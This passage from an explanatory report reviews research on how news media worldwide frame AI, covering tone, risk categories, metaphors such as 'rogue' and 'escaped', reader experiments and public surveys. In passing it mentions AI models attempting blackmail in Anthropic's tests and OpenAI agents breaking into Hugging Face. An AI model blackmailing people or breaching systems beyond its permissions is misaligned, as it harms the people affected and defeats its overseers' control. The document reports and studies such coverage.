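North American outlets were the most negative in both the AI articles and the comparison articles, though they were less negative about AI. The relative difference between the two sets was largest in China, where AI articles were about half as likely to be negative as the comparison articles.

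North American articles about AI were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral. Negative articles tend to have cautionary morals, so the researchers wanted to know how large the gap would be between articles with the same tone. An invented example with 100 articles from each of two regions shows how adjusting for tone works.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Negative articles with a cautionary moral | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
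| Other articles with a cautionary moral | 20 of 50 | 32 of 80 |
| All articles with a cautionary moral | 60% | 48% |

The share of articles with a cautionary moral is 12 points higher in Region A, but only because more of its articles are negative. In both regions, 80 percent of the negative articles and 40 percent of the others have such a moral, so adjusting for tone would reduce the gap to zero.

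Piper and Pearman made this adjustment with a statistical model that also allowed for differences between the two language models and between prompts. The gap fell from 15.1 points to 5.0, and it stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 when they left out each newspaper in turn. The remaining gap was with Chinese and Indian outlets. Once tone was equal, Middle Eastern outlets were about as likely as North American ones to have cautionary morals.

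The researchers conclude in the abstract that a general negativity in North American news largely explains the pattern, "rather than" heightened concern about AI. Adjusting for tone can't establish that. A reporter who thinks a chatbot is dangerous will probably write a negative article with a cautionary moral, so concern about AI could produce both the tone and the moral. The adjustment would then remove some of the concern the researchers were looking for. They acknowledge in their limitations that data of this kind can't show what caused what.

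The wording of the prompts makes the result harder to interpret. Both versions of the tone question printed in the appendix are about how the story portrays AI, not how negative it is in general. For an article about AI, this is close to asking about caution. AI was at most a minor subject in the comparison articles, so it is hard to tell what the models were scoring there. If the researchers used the same questions for both groups, the 40.8 percent is a poor measure of how negative North American news is about everything else. A better baseline would be a random sample of everything the outlets published, scored for general tone.

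The tone of a region's coverage also depends on which AI stories its news outlets have to report. In North America, Piper and Pearman found the most negative coverage in articles about politics, media, entertainment and law, while articles about health care, computer chips, retail and finance were generally more positive. Journalists work in the media, one of the industries they covered most negatively, and they may be better informed about its troubles or more upset by them.

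According to Piper and Pearman, an earlier comparison of 12 countries also found relatively negative coverage in North America. That study, *Global news media coverage of artificial intelligence (AI)* by Muhammad Ittefaq and colleagues (2025), examined frames and sentiment with older software methods, so the difference in tone probably doesn't depend on asking a chatbot for morals. The reason for the difference is still uncertain.

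Piper and Pearman's set of articles also ends in September 2024, before Claude's blackmail test and the Hugging Face break-in. The media-monitoring company Carma analyzed 12,000 articles from 2025. In Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*, the company reports that 57 percent were positive and that Europe was more cautious. Carma used 500 outlets and its own scoring, so its result can't show whether coverage has become more or less positive since 2024.

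### Extinction among other harms

A negative article about AI may be about layoffs or about the end of the world. To separate such harms, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to identify articles that reported at least one harm, summarize the harms and sort them into categories. This produced a set of 16,312 articles, each of which could count in more than one category.

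| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | lost jobs, fake election news | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | overreliance, loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | sexual deepfakes, violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential | extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | energy and water use | 1.9% |

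Articles on existential risk made up 7.2 percent of the articles that reported harm, and just under 3 percent of the 42,853 AI articles the researchers started with. Neither figure is a count of monster stories, because the category includes sober reports of experts' fears.

Existential risk appeared in 9.0 percent of the articles about harm in Europe and the Middle East, compared with 6.7 percent in North America. This is consistent with the finding that Middle Eastern outlets are more positive than North American ones, because outlets in a region can publish few articles about harm and still mention existential risk in a larger share of them.

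Labeling errors may also explain part of the regional differences. When Allaham and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 1,060 harms that people had labeled, its average F1 score was only 0.60. They kept the six categories in which it found at least 70 percent of the cases, but in a few of those, only slightly more than 60 percent of its labels were correct. Errors this frequent could easily produce a gap of about two points between regions.

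Some groups of articles are also tiny. In Oceania, 23.1 percent of harm articles from right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk, the highest figure for any political group in any region, and 61.5 percent mentioned societal risks. Those percentages are consistent with 3 and 8 articles out of 13, and the researchers describe right-leaning outlets as only marginally present in the region.

The same researchers, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, looked more closely at politics in a second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). They sorted harms reported in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa into seven categories. GPT-4o did better on these categories, with an average F1 score of 0.90 on 300 examples. South African outlets reported economic, social or environmental harm in 44.6 percent of their harm articles, compared with 25.1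 percent in Israel. British and Australian outlets gave most attention to deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, at about 38 percent.

The 7,893 American articles were also labeled by their outlet's political leaning, as rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-leaning outlets reported discrimination or toxic content in 36 percent of their articles and left-leaning outlets in 25 percent, but the two groups focused on different victims. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had portrayed the American founding fathers as people of color and that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of color and on police who wrongly arrested a pregnant woman after a facial recognition match.

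Within the category for system safety and failures, left-leaning outlets tended to describe unreliable products, such as a chatbot with "crude guardrails" that users could easily break. Right-leaning outlets concentrated on AI that might "annihilate" humankind or escape human control. Both kinds of article count toward the same total, although only the second resembles the runaway frame.

Allaham and colleagues support this contrast with examples rather than counts. Right-leaning outlets supplied only about 460 of the American articles, so one or two busy websites could account for much of the contrast. The evidence for a political divide in Britain is mixed. The researchers cite a 2018 study in which right-leaning outlets stressed economics and national security while left-leaning ones stressed ethics, and a later study of headlines that found no strong polarization.

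Both of these studies leave out most paywalled articles, whereas many of the newspapers in Piper and Pearman's study charge for access. The 27-country study includes no Latin American outlets, and all three studies use only articles in English, which excludes the news that many people in India or South Africa read.

### Frankenstein in Spanish, fire in Chinese

These large studies measure topics, tone and morals, which don't show whether a reporter used a monster or escape metaphor. For example, the headlines *Tech firm's AI creation turns on its makers* and *Company left test program's internet access open* could both have a moral about responsibility, but only the first uses a monster metaphor. A few smaller studies examine metaphors, or at least mentions of Frankenstein, in other languages.

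Ramírez Plascencia (2020), in *Tropicalizing Frankenstein in Latin America*, analyzed 14 articles about AI and robots in Spanish and Portuguese. One headline was "Frankenstein, the singularity and the end of humanity", and another read "we have created a Frankenstein". The writer of one article, though, calls AI a Frankenstein monster because only a few experts can understand its algorithms. The danger here is that the public can't follow how a computer makes decisions, even if the monster attacks no one.

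Five of the 14 articles said that robots would replace factory workers, and five included the fear that our own creation could destroy us. Ramírez Plascencia lists one article with this fear among those that opposed regulating AI and another among those that supported it. Since he chose the articles partly to study Frankenstein's influence, they can't show how common comparisons to Frankenstein are in the Latin American press.

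*A Critical Metaphor Analysis of the Representations of AI in Online News* (Zhang, 2025) found that the main metaphors in 59 articles from mainland China presented AI as a human, a journey, water, fire and a revolution. Together they portrayed AI as an all-powerful assistant and a fast-growing individual with great potential, so news coverage can evidently make AI seem very human without making it seem hostile. Monsters and prisoners were not among the main metaphors, although they may have appeared less often.

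Calm-sounding metaphors can also hide who is responsible. Mansyur and Jufri (2025), in *Conceptual operation strategies of artificial intelligence metaphors in Indonesian mass media*, studied ten articles and found AI described as a thinking machine, a decision-maker and a data-driven system. They argue that describing AI as data-driven makes it look neutral and draws attention away from the people who select the data. This description might leave readers with nobody to blame for a bad decision, unlike a monster story, which has a reckless creator.

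Russian coverage also seems fairly calm. Ilyinova and Kochetova (2024), in *Mediatization of Artificial Intelligence Concept in the Russian Language Media Discourse*, sorted 243 texts by theme and found that positive capabilities and investment dominated, while "impending danger" was uncommon. But a text's theme doesn't show which metaphors it uses, and more than half of the texts came from business newspapers, whose readers want to know about investment.

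These studies provide too little evidence to conclude that news outlets in the West and Latin America describe AI as a monster while those in Asia do not. The researchers chose different kinds of articles, from different years, and identified metaphors by different rules. These choices affect how often a metaphor is found. For example, a study will find more references to Frankenstein if the researchers search for the name.

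Translation also makes comparison harder because it can change what a phrase suggests. If a Spanish reporter describes a program as "fuera de control", a translator could write "out of control" or "rogue", and only "rogue" might suggest a scoundrel. Coders should therefore work with the original wording, in a language they know well.

The Hugging Face break-in would be a good event for such a comparison because reporters everywhere had the same recorded facts. Researchers could code how outlets in several countries described the agents in the same weeks, analyzing wire stories separately. They would also need a baseline for metaphors, such as how the same outlets describe human hackers, computer viruses and bad weather. A tabloid that regularly calls storms "monster" and animals "rogue" may use the same words for an AI agent without being especially worried about AI.

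## Experiments on readers

To test whether a word like "rogue" makes readers more afraid of AI, researchers have to write versions of a text that differ only in wording and randomly assign readers to them. Comparing people who read many stories about "rogue" AI with people who read few can't isolate the word's effect, because anxious people may seek out such stories, and the stories may report worse events. Psychologists have run randomized experiments on metaphors for crime, and they disagree about whether the metaphors matter. In the few experiments on AI described here, human-like wording had little or no immediate effect on readers' opinions, but alarming articles and headlines changed some opinions.

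### Why chance decides who reads what

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 1,000 people to read one of two versions of a news story, 500 to each. In one version, an AI agent "left" its test environment. The other is identical except that "escaped" replaces "left". Afterward, 50 percent of those who read "left" and 60 percent of those who read "escaped" want the company to shut the agent down. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have been similar in age, politics and existing fear of AI, so either the wording or chance caused the gap. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 500 tries. A gap of 3 points would be much less convincing, since chance would produce one that large about a third of the time.

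Comparing regular readers of two newspapers would not isolate the effect of the wording, because adjusting the results for age and politics does not correct for unmeasured differences between the readers. Comparing the same people's opinions before and after the Hugging Face break-in would not isolate it either, because people learned of the event and first saw the words used to describe it at the same time.

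The two versions of a story have to report the same facts, because random assignment shows only that something in the text caused the difference in readers' responses. If the "escaped" version also mentioned stolen passwords, that detail might have caused the difference instead of the metaphor.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on metaphor and opinion are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in the invented city of Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighborhood, and the others read that it was a "virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighborhood. Both versions had the same crime statistics.

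The students then wrote what Addison should do. Two coders, who didn't know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police and harsher penalties, and reform, such as better schools and less poverty. Of the students who had read about a beast, 74 percent proposed enforcement, compared with 56 percent of those who had read about a virus.

Four follow-up experiments, each with about 170 to 250 people, tested how this worked. In two of them, participants chose an issue to investigate further instead of proposing a solution. The table gives the share of people who favored enforcement.

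| How "beast" or "virus" appeared | Task | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| In several vivid phrases | propose a solution | 74% | 56% |
| Once, in the first sentence | propose a solution | 71% | 54% |
| Only in a synonym exercise before the report | propose a solution | 64% | 65% |
| Once, in the first sentence | choose what to investigate | 40% | 22% |
| Once, in the last sentence | choose what to investigate | 31% | 36% |

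The synonym exercise suggests that thinking about beasts doesn't make people want more police unless the word describes crime. The word's early position also seems to matter. The crime report goes on to say that the city's "defense systems have weakened", which could bring to mind a broken fence after "beast" and a weak immune system after "virus". When the metaphor came at the end, people had already interpreted phrases like this without it. If this explanation is right, a metaphor is best placed in a headline to influence how people read the rest of a story. But the evidence about position comes from only two experiments.

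Thibodeau and Boroditsky also asked 28 people what a city should do about a literal virus or wild beast. For the virus, people wanted to find the source, develop a vaccine and teach hygiene. For the beast, they all wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it. The monster metaphor implies the same remedies for AI as for the beast, and this part of the crime experiments is the closest to the language in AI news.

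Few participants noticed the metaphor's influence. When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, only 3 percent of the students picked the metaphor, and most picked the statistics. Asking newspaper readers whether the word "rogue" affected them would therefore be an unreliable way to measure its effect.

The effects were also large. In the experiments where the metaphor was a single word at the start, it changed the share of enforcement answers by 18 to 22 percentage points, after controlling for what participants thought police officers were for. The share among Republicans differed from that among other participants by only about 8 points.

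### A failed replication and a reply

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers reported four similar experiments that found no effect of the metaphors. They followed the method of Thibodeau and Boroditsky's second set of studies, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), in which people chose from five policies. They added a version that began "Crime is a problem" and versions without phrases like "defense systems" that might extend the metaphor. In two experiments, they also asked people for their preferences before showing them any text.

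The first three experiments had about 250 people each, which gave them less than a 30 percent chance of detecting a small effect. Steen and colleagues therefore ran a fourth with 1,026 Americans, who ranked the five policies. A score of 2 meant a person's top two policies were both enforcement, and 0 meant both were reform. The average score was 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem".

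In these experiments, reading about crime made people favor enforcement more, but the metaphor made no difference. The average score rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States. The report described a sudden outbreak of crime, so people may have wanted a quick response.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*. They argued that misclassifying one of the five policies, neighborhood watch programs and community outreach, had hidden the effect. Earlier analyses had counted it as enforcement because 35 people in 2011 gave it an average rating of 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement). In 2014, a new group of 242 people gave it an average of 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified it as reform in the data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment, using only the 350 people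 who had read the original beast or virus text. Readers of the beast version were about 5 percentage points more likely to choose enforcement than readers of the virus version. A new experiment with 526 people found a gap of the same size.

The meaning of "neighborhood watch" may well have changed, but a result that depends so heavily on how that one policy is coded is fragile. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined the two sets of data and kept the old coding, readers of the *virus* version appeared to favor enforcement more, the opposite of what their theory predicts.

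Their last experiment avoids this problem by leaving out neighborhood watches. It asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and better education. Among people who had read about a beast, 61.0 percent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 percent of those who had read about a virus. If the metaphors made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about four times in 100. Republicans and Democrats differed by 22 points on the same question, so the newer data did not support the claim that a metaphor matters more than party.

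A metaphor might therefore change a policy preference by 5 to 8 points, or not at all. The original gap of 18 points looks too high. Steen and colleagues suggest that people may need a metaphor only for subjects they find hard to picture, and crime is not one of them. AI agents are harder to picture, so metaphors could have more influence on opinions about them, which is a reason to run the experiment with AI.

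### The same articles with and without a thinking machine

Betty Li Hou and colleagues tested the effect of describing AI in human terms in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, published in June 2026. They recruited 900 people in the United States without a computer science background and kept the 815 who answered at least seven of nine reading questions correctly. Each person read three articles totaling seven to eight pages.

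Four of the five packets contained neutral articles explaining a technology, two about large language models and two about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. For each technology, the researchers edited the same articles to produce one version that described it in human-like terms and a plainer one. The human-like version says that nobody fully understands how the language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version says that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

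Participants answered five groups of questions before and after reading:

- Who is responsible when AI contributes to a harm? Participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system itself. In one example, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours.
- Could humans lose control of AI?
- Will AI replace human workers, such as doctors and teachers?
- How well can testing make AI safe?
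- Is AI good or bad for society?

On each of 13 measures, the researchers compared how much people's answers changed after the human-like version with how much they changed after the plainer one. They assigned the packets at random, so a difference between those changes would suggest that the wording caused it.

### Bayes factors

An ordinary significance test can fail to find an effect, but it can't tell a researcher whether there is no effect or just too little data. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results:

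Bayes factor for no effect = P(data if wording has no effect) / P(data if wording has an effect)

For loss of control, with both technologies combined, the Bayes factor was 7.14, meaning the answers were about seven times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it made one. The probability that the wording has no effect also depends on what a person believed beforehand, because they must multiply their earlier odds of no effect by the Bayes factor. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely would now put the probability of no effect at about 88 percent, while someone who had thought an effect four times as likely as no effect would put it at 64 percent.

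The researchers follow the convention that a Bayes factor between 1/3 and 3 is inconclusive or weak evidence, one above 3 is moderate, and one above 10 is strong. The table shows their main results. One column covers a packet of alarming articles they called "Doomsday", for which they tested whether people's answers changed between the two surveys.

| Question | Human-like against plain wording | Before and after "Doomsday" |
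|---|---|---|
| User's responsibility | no effect (6.67) | no change (4.83) |
| Developer's responsibility | no effect (6.36) | no change (3.27) |
| AI system's responsibility | no effect (7.32) | inconclusive |
| Loss of control | no effect (7.14) | inconclusive |
| Replacement of workers, combined | no effect (9.17) | no change (7.01) |
| Safety testing | no effect (7.96) | less confidence (36.87) |
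| AI's impact on society | no effect (8.21) | more negative (147,324) |

With the technologies combined, the evidence favored no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 measures. It was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence favored no effect on only seven measures. Loss of control was among the inconclusive ones, with a Bayes factor of 1.94.

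The evidence against small effects is also weaker than these figures suggest. To calculate a Bayes factor, researchers have to choose an effect size to test for. Hou and colleagues assumed a typical effect of about one-eighth of the scale's width, or half a point on a five-point scale, and then repeated the calculation with half that size. Of the 26 results for the two technologies separately, 17 favored no effect by a factor of at least 3 at the original size. At the smaller size, only 5 did, and none provided even moderate evidence for an effect. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that human-like wording doesn't change opinions much in one sitting, but it provides little evidence about an effect as small as the one in the later crime experiments.

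### When the articles themselves are alarming

The 97 people who read the "Doomsday" packet came away with a worse view of AI's impact on society and less confidence in safety testing, which shows that opinions could change during the experiment. The packet contained excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's June 2025 report on blackmail and other misbehavior in tests.

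Hou and colleagues measured this packet's effect by comparing the same people's answers before and after reading it, without a control text. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had objected to similar comparisons in the crime experiments. Some people stick to their first answer to seem consistent, and others change it because they wonder why anyone would ask twice. For safety testing, the comparison is further weakened because the questions differed before and after reading.

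The neutral packets can serve as the missing control because the researchers assigned all five packets at random and published the averages. Readers of the neutral packets became more positive about AI's impact by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale, while "Doomsday" readers became more negative by 0.4. Confidence in safety testing rose by about 0.2 points among the neutral readers and fell by 0.3 among the "Doomsday" readers. Both gaps are about half a point, so the two main findings hold up.

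Comparison with the neutral groups also changes how the result on loss of control looks. Agreement fell in every group, probably because the statements people judged after reading were more extreme. Before reading, they judged claims such as whether AI can influence people's opinions, and afterward, whether humans might become unable to turn advanced systems off. Agreement fell by only 0.14 points among "Doomsday" readers, but by 0.29 to 0.75 points in the neutral groups. The alarming articles may therefore have raised concern about losing control by roughly 0.4 points relative to the neutral packets combined. Hou and colleagues report no test of this difference, so it is only a hint, but their inconclusive result shouldn't be read as evidence that such articles leave this fear unchanged.

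Participants also described a picture of a conversation with a chatbot, once before and once after reading. A language model counted the human-like phrases in their descriptions, and its counts agreed well with the researchers' own marking of a sample. "Doomsday" readers used more such phrases afterward. The paper calls this "strong evidence", but the Bayes factor it gives is 2.671, which is weak by its own convention. The next paragraph of the paper describes a slightly larger figure, 2.893, as weak. Either the number or the word "strong" is a mistake. Unless the researchers correct the number, the result at most suggests that frightening articles lead people to write about AI as if it were human.

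The "Doomsday" packet differed from the others in subject as well as language, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of alarming language. Its readers learned that models had attempted blackmail in tests, and a plainly worded account of the same tests might have worried them just as much.

### Does human-like wording win trust?

Critics of human-like wording often worry that it makes people trust AI too much, which is almost the opposite of fearing it. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested this in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* with 954 people and eight pairs of invented products, including drones, tutoring apps and legal advisers. Each participant saw one product in a pair described in human-like terms and the other in plainer ones, with the wording assigned at random. They then chose the product they would trust more for themselves, the one they thought would work better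 for users in general, or both.

For personal trust, people chose the human-like description 2,544 times (51 percent) and the plainer one 2,441 times (49 percent), a difference that chance could easily produce. The result for users in general was almost identical.

Some products were exceptions. People preferred human-like descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants, even after the researchers switched to a different kind of human-like wording. They preferred plainer descriptions of drones in the first of two studies, but not in the second. With so many comparisons, a few exceptions should turn up by chance. Age was the only personal characteristic related to the preference, mainly because people aged 61 to 65 liked the human-like versions.

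Participants had to choose one product even if they trusted neither, and some explained that they had picked the one that could do less damage. Inie and colleagues' result therefore shows that the wording rarely affected which of the two products people chose, but not whether it raised or lowered their trust in both.

Making the system more human-like may have a clearer effect. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,256 people that varied the design of a chatbot that gave financial advice. When people with little financial knowledge found the chatbot more human-like, they trusted its competence more and saw its advice as less risky. Among people who knew a lot about finance, those who found it more human-like saw more risk. The experiment doesn't test the effects of journalism, because people reading a news story aren't using the system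 it describes, but it suggests that people don't always find a more human-like machine more frightening.

### Do stories about extinction distract people?

Other experiments varied the content of AI news instead of its wording. Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen reported in 2025 that framing affects Americans' support for developing AI. Hou and colleagues cite this work as a reason for including articles that focus openly on risk.

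A common complaint about stories of AI catastrophe is that they draw attention away from harms that are already happening. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how people assess risks in public debate, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States but also in Britain.

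Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style between newspapers wouldn't affect the results.

Headlines about existential risk made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, the same headlines also made people rate AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing present harms, whereas the distraction theory predicts that those harms would seem less serious. In the third experiment, this rating rose by 0.12 points, which was no longer significant after correcting for multiple tests.

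One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the expected impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed significance after the correction, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment, where the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction. People in the third experiment also considered present harms much more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

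This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people forget about biased software. But the people in the experiment could worry about both, whereas editors have limited front-page space and governments have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* therefore treats the effect on institutions, including funding and regulation, as an open question.

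The control group read no headlines, which is a smaller weakness. Steen and colleagues found that reading about crime made people favor enforcement regardless of the wording, and reading anything worrying about AI might similarly raise concern about all its risks. That could explain why headlines about extinction slightly increased worry about present harms in the first experiment.

### From "think" to "escaped"

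None of these experiments tested a news story that described AI as escaping, as a prisoner or as "rogue". The crime experiments used a metaphor similar to the monster, but applied it to crime. Hou and colleagues tested descriptions of AI, but their human-like version mostly used mild words such as "learn", "understand" and "think". Readers used to hearing that computers "think" may not notice that word the way they might notice "broke out of the lab", which describes an event.

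This difference matters because a reporter can often replace "think" without changing what an article reports, but "escaped" is harder to replace. It can mislead readers about where the program is, as in the invented case of the program that downloaded a software library. The "Doomsday" packet suggests that people do respond to alarming facts, so the finding that human-like wording had little effect can't settle whether escape metaphors affect readers.

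Hou and colleagues' questions about responsibility are a more direct test of the claim that "rogue" excuses companies. Articles that described AI as the one acting did not lead readers to blame the AI system more or the developer less. But the questions were about harms the articles didn't cover, mostly ordinary mistakes such as errors in a report. By contrast, a reader judging OpenAI after a story about its "rogue" agents would be judging the company and event in the story. The result is some evidence against the claim but does not rule it out.

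Researchers could run a direct test with the invented download case. Every participant would read the same log under one of several headlines, and the log would state that an employee had left the internet block off. Participants would then answer questions about what happened, what the program was trying to do, who was responsible and what the company should do next. Answers to the first question would show whether a headline's metaphor had misled people about the facts, and the other answers would show whether it affected their judgment even when they had the facts right.

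Researchers would need to choose a neutral headline carefully. Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that "problem" was not a fair comparison for "beast" or "virus", because people rated it 58 out of 100 for how severe it made crime sound, compared with about 80 for the metaphors. "Made an unapproved connection" also sounds less serious than "broke out", so a difference in how readers respond to those headlines might come from their severity rather than the escape metaphor. One solution is to add a headline that is literal but grave, such as *AI test program breaches company's security rules*.

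The experiment would also have to be large. If a metaphor raised the share of people blaming the company from 50 to 55 percent, researchers would need about 1,600 people per headline for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. Hou and colleagues had fewer than 200 per packet.

### One reading or many

Participants in the experiments on wording gave their answers within a single session, but people who follow the news may see the "escape" metaphor applied to AI many times a year. Thibodeau and Boroditsky expected metaphors to have more influence in ordinary life, where writers repeat and extend them. Hou and colleagues suggest that small changes could build up over time, or matter because so many people read about AI. Neither team tested these ideas.

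The crime experiments suggest how a small effect might grow. People who read about crime described as a "beast" were more likely to want information about police and prisons, and reading that information would have given them more reasons to think about crime in those terms. Similarly, someone who has just read about an AI described as a "fugitive" might click on a story about stronger containment and skip one about the company's management.

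Repetition could also weaken a metaphor. Newspaper readers may eventually stop noticing the image in "rogue", as programmers have with "sandbox". They will also come across competing descriptions, including articles that object to the word. An effect that a questionnaire detects a few minutes after people read a headline may be gone by the next day.

To test whether repeated exposure to a metaphor has an effect that a single reading doesn't, researchers could send people a news digest for several weeks, randomly assigning each person to a version that always uses "escaped" or one that always uses "left the test environment". They would ask for readers' opinions after the first issue, after the last and again a month later. Repetition would have had a lasting effect if the gap between the groups grew between the first and last issues and was still there a month later.

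## Surveys and interviews on how the public pictures AI

When researchers asked Americans to compare AI to something, the most common answers were tools, brains, search engines and assistants. Comparisons to monsters were too rare to form their own category, and almost none of the published answers compared AI to a prisoner. Polls from the fall of 2026 nevertheless found widespread worry about AI, including about keeping it under human control. The wording and dates of the polls don't support attributing this worry to coverage of the Hugging Face break-in.

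### "AI is like"

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked almost 13,000 Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works. Participants completed a sentence that began "AI is like" and gave a reason. The researchers recruited about 1,000 people a month between May 2023 and August 2024 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. They lost four of those months to technical problems. They also discarded 276 answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's, which left about 11,800.

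They call the sample nationally representative, but in most months fewer than 2 percent of participants were 65 or older, compared with more than a fifth of American adults. About two-thirds had at least a bachelor's degree, also well above the national share.

Software converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then grouped answers with similar numbers. This produced 50 groups covering about 80 percent of the answers. The researchers discussed these groups and merged related ones until they had 20. For example, they combined answers about stringing ideas together with answers about a chef combining ingredients, and called the result "synthesizer". The software then added leftover answers that were close enough to one of the 20.

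Tools and brains were the largest groups, with about 10 percent of answers each. Search engines had 9 percent, and assistants and robots had 8 percent each. Thieves were the smallest group, with 57 answers, or 0.5 percent.

None of the 20 groups was for monsters, but some people may still have pictured something threatening. The software grouped answers mainly by what people compared AI to, so a friendly image and a frightening one could end up in the same group. The table paraphrases some of the published answers.

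| Group | Share of answers | A mild answer | A threatening answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 8% | a robot that fills Amazon orders | the Terminator |
| Future shaper | 5% | Edison's light bulb | a runaway train that might crash into towns |
| Genie | 4% | a wizard in a library of spells | the man behind the curtain in *The Wizard of Oz*, who ends up controlling everything |
| Animal | 2% | a dog learning tricks | a tame wolf that could be dangerous |
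| God | 1% | a deity that knows everything | the biggest threat to our existence besides nuclear proliferation |
| Folklore character | 1% | a fairy godmother | a golem that destroys its creator |

Threatening images were probably a small minority, because the researchers found that even people who chose potentially sinister comparisons, such as a genie, mostly wrote about what AI could do for them. Someone would have to read all the answers and code them for danger to find out how common such images were.

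The golem, a clay figure brought to life in Jewish legend, is the closest of these to the monster in news stories. The participant who chose it wrote that a golem has no will except its creator's, and that it will "inevitably turn on its creator and destroy them". So a person can picture AI as a monster without thinking it wants anything, although headlines about an AI turning on its makers usually imply that it does.

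The person who compared AI to a runaway train wrote that "we can't stop it at this point", which fits the runaway frame. Images of confinement are harder to find. One person compared AI to a bonsai tree that can't grow beyond its pot, and another to a friend who can't get up and leave. Neither described the AI as minding this, whereas Sydney's messages became famous for expressing a longing for freedom.

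The survey probably drew fewer monster metaphors because it asked people to explain how AI works, which naturally brings calculators and brains to mind. A question about how AI could go wrong might have drawn more mentions of golems. The survey also ended nine months before Anthropic reported Claude's blackmail attempts, and almost two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Warmer, more human and less trusted as a thief

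Cheng and colleagues scored every answer for human-likeness, warmth and competence. They measured human-likeness with AnthroScore, the pronoun-based method that Cheng had helped develop, and counted the share of answers that scored above zero. For warmth, they used lists of words that earlier researchers had classified as warm or cold. Software then scored each answer from −1 to 1, based on whether its meaning was closer to the warm words or the cold ones. They scored competence in the same way.

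These scores are more useful as averages than for single answers. The software classified "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" as warm, but "Like an imaginary friend" as cold.

Over the survey period, the share of human-like answers rose by 34 percent and average warmth by 41 percent, while average competence fell by 8 percent. Respondents compared AI to teachers, friends and assistants more often, and to computers and search engines less often. The increase in warmth may be small in absolute terms, because zero is the middle of the scale and a change from 0.05 to 0.07 would count as a 40 percent increase.

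News coverage had been moving in a different direction. Ryazanov and colleagues found that danger language became more common in AI news during the six months after ChatGPT's launch, while the share of sentences describing "AI" as a thinker or speaker fell. The articles they studied end at about the time this survey begins, so the two results don't contradict each other. The more alarming news evidently didn't stop people from comparing AI to friends and teachers more often over the following year.

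Participants also rated how much they trusted AI to be accurate, beneficial and safe, and how willing they were to rely on it or share information with it. People who compared AI to a thief scored about 0.6 points lower on the five-point trust scale than otherwise similar people, and were also less willing to use it. Those who compared it to a brain or a god scored slightly higher on both. People who compared it to an assistant, friend, teacher or library also tended to trust it more, apparently because those comparisons scored as warm and competent.

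Metaphors accounted for only a little of the variation in trust. Age, gender, race, the date and use of AI tools explained 12 percent of it. Adding the 20 metaphors raised this to 15 percent, and adding the three scores raised it to 21 percent. The result for thieves rests on only 57 people, who usually complained that AI copies other people's work or takes their jobs. We can't tell from their distrust how people would feel about an AI they pictured as a fugitive.

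The researchers acknowledge that the survey can't show whether a metaphor changes people's trust in AI. Someone who already distrusts AI may choose "thief" to express that. Participants also gave their metaphor before rating their trust, so someone who had just called AI a thief may have rated it low to be consistent.

The study also found that older people trusted AI more than younger ones, which contradicts earlier research. But the participants' average age was about 38 and few were over 65, so we can't conclude much about the elderly from this result.

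### How people who work in AI explain their pictures of it

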